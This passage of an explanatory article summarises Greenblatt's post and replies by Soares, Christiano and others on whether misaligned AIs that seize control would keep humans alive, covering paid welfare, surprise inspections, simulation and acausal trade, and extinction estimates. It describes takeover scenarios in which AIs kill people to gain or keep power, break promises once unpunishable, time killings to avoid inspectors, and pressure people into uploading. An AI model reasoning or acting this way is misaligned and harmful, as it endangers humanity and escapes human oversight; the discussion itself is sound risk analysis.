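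People disagree about what makes a life worth having, so no single demand would suit everyone. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suspects that many people would fear being uploaded and sold to an alien zoo more than dying, especially if they believed their souls would live on. An audience that wanted to respect their wishes would have to reward the AI for leaving them alone or, if the AI couldn't, for letting them die.

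Paying for welfare could also invite threats. Greenblatt considers it unlikely but possible that an AI would harm people to pressure someone who cared about them, or that another party would pay it to do so. He thinks this would probably be worse for the victims than death. To avoid encouraging such threats, a party that rewards good treatment has to be known for refusing to pay when someone threatens bad treatment.

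### How long it would last

A one-time reward protects people only until the AI receives it. If aliens visit once, approve of what they see, give the AI a star and leave for good, the AI has no further reason to keep anyone alive.

Inspections that might come at any time would protect people for longer. Suppose getting rid of people would save the AI one unit of resources a year, but it would lose a million units if visitors found them gone. Keeping people for another year is then worthwhile for the AI if the chance of a visit that year is above one in a million.

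The visits would also have to be a surprise. An AI that saw a ship leave for Earth from 100 million light years away, at 99 per cent of the speed of light, would have about a million years before it arrived to kill everyone, use the resources this freed and regrow humanity from genomes. If the ship came from 1,000 light years away, the AI would have only about ten years, which is too short to raise a generation of adults. Distant inspectors would therefore need a probe nearby, or some way to tell recreated people from survivors.

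Simulators don't have to keep coming back, because they reward a commitment made in advance. People in base reality would depend on that commitment alone. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promises to humans, since they couldn't punish it for breaking them. If the AI failed to bind itself properly, this objection would apply as soon as it was sure that nobody else could punish it either.

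The AI might never be sure that the test was over. Turchin wants it to suspect that it is in a simulation with an unknown number of levels. Even if one set of simulators revealed themselves and rewarded it, another set might be watching them all from the level above. But this would restrain only an AI that took such possibilities seriously, and that AI would have to guess what the next set of simulators wanted.

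An acausal partner doesn't need to make repeat visits either, because its prediction covers what the AI does long after the takeover. If the partner wants people to live for a billion years, an AI that would kill them in the second year doesn't qualify. But the partner might be able to offer only enough for a decade, in which case an AI that kept the bargain exactly would spare people for ten years and then kill them.

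### How likely people are to survive at all

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half the people then alive will die, and the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent. He describes his post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and leaves aside most complications that arise if humanity is already in a simulation. Matolcsi quotes a similar estimate from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill billions.

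Greenblatt arrives at his figures by considering three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry makes the Earth uninhabitable, or they use it for materials | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| The AIs want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
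| Killing people helps the AIs take or keep power | 5%, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | About a quarter of people die on average, on the same condition |

Together, these give roughly a one in four chance of extinction. In the other three quarters of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the expected share of people who die.

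Rewards from outside mainly affect deaths from industry. Greenblatt estimates about an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because simulators, acausal partners or aliens would compensate them. He puts the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at about 20 per cent. The AIs might be too impatient to accept the delay, or competing so fiercely that any AI that stopped to save people would fall behind. They might also never get round to it, as large organisations often fail to do small things they would quite like to do. Combining the two figures gives about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and suffices.

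In reply to a commenter, he guessed that 60 per cent of the small motive came from trade and the rest from the AIs' own preferences. Another commenter argues that an AI that cares slightly about humans may still prefer an extra galaxy, with its hundred billion stars, to one preserved Earth. Trade has an advantage over weak affection in that case, because an outside party could offer the AI more than a galaxy in exchange for preserving Earth.

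Greenblatt agrees with Matolcsi that a small motive would do little for people who were in the way during the takeover.

His estimates also depend on what counts as death. Being uploaded doesn't count as death if the person agreed to it or would accept it after thinking it over. It does if they would still object, including because they disliked what happened to them afterwards. An upload that is paused and never restarted also counts as dead, though he thinks running one takes so few resources that any motive would be enough. If everyone has died and an AI later creates humans with no real connection to the people now alive, he doesn't count them as survivors. By these rules, a forged record or stored genomes would not count as survival, but a scan might if the person was happy to wake up in a computer.

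The commenter who raised the possibility of stasis considers this standard for consent too loose. An AI might manoeuvre people into choosing between death, a bare life in a shelter and a much richer life as software. Most might choose life as software, but the commenter would call their consent ambiguous at best. The commenter also put the chance that trade would save people from something like death at 50 per cent at most, and said it would be below 1 per cent if not for doubts about the reasoning.

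After the discussion, Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic and raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity, or do something about as bad to them, from around 25 to around 35 per cent. He still thought it about 75 per cent likely that trade would give AIs enough reason to keep people alive, provided that the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more in trade for a different outcome.

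Yudkowsky and Soares think people would almost certainly die. Replying to Greenblatt, Soares said that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that the people now alive were unlikely to satisfy them best. He thought that an AI selling people to aliens was too specific an outcome to deserve a high probability, and expected most versions of it to involve a step that most people would call death. If an AI sold several copies of someone, or an alien altered their mind before waking them billions of years later, he thought the meaning of "death" would become unclear.

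Greenblatt and Soares agree that humanity would lose control of its future either way. Greenblatt doesn't think people should act very differently now if a takeover would kill 25 per cent of them rather than 90 per cent.
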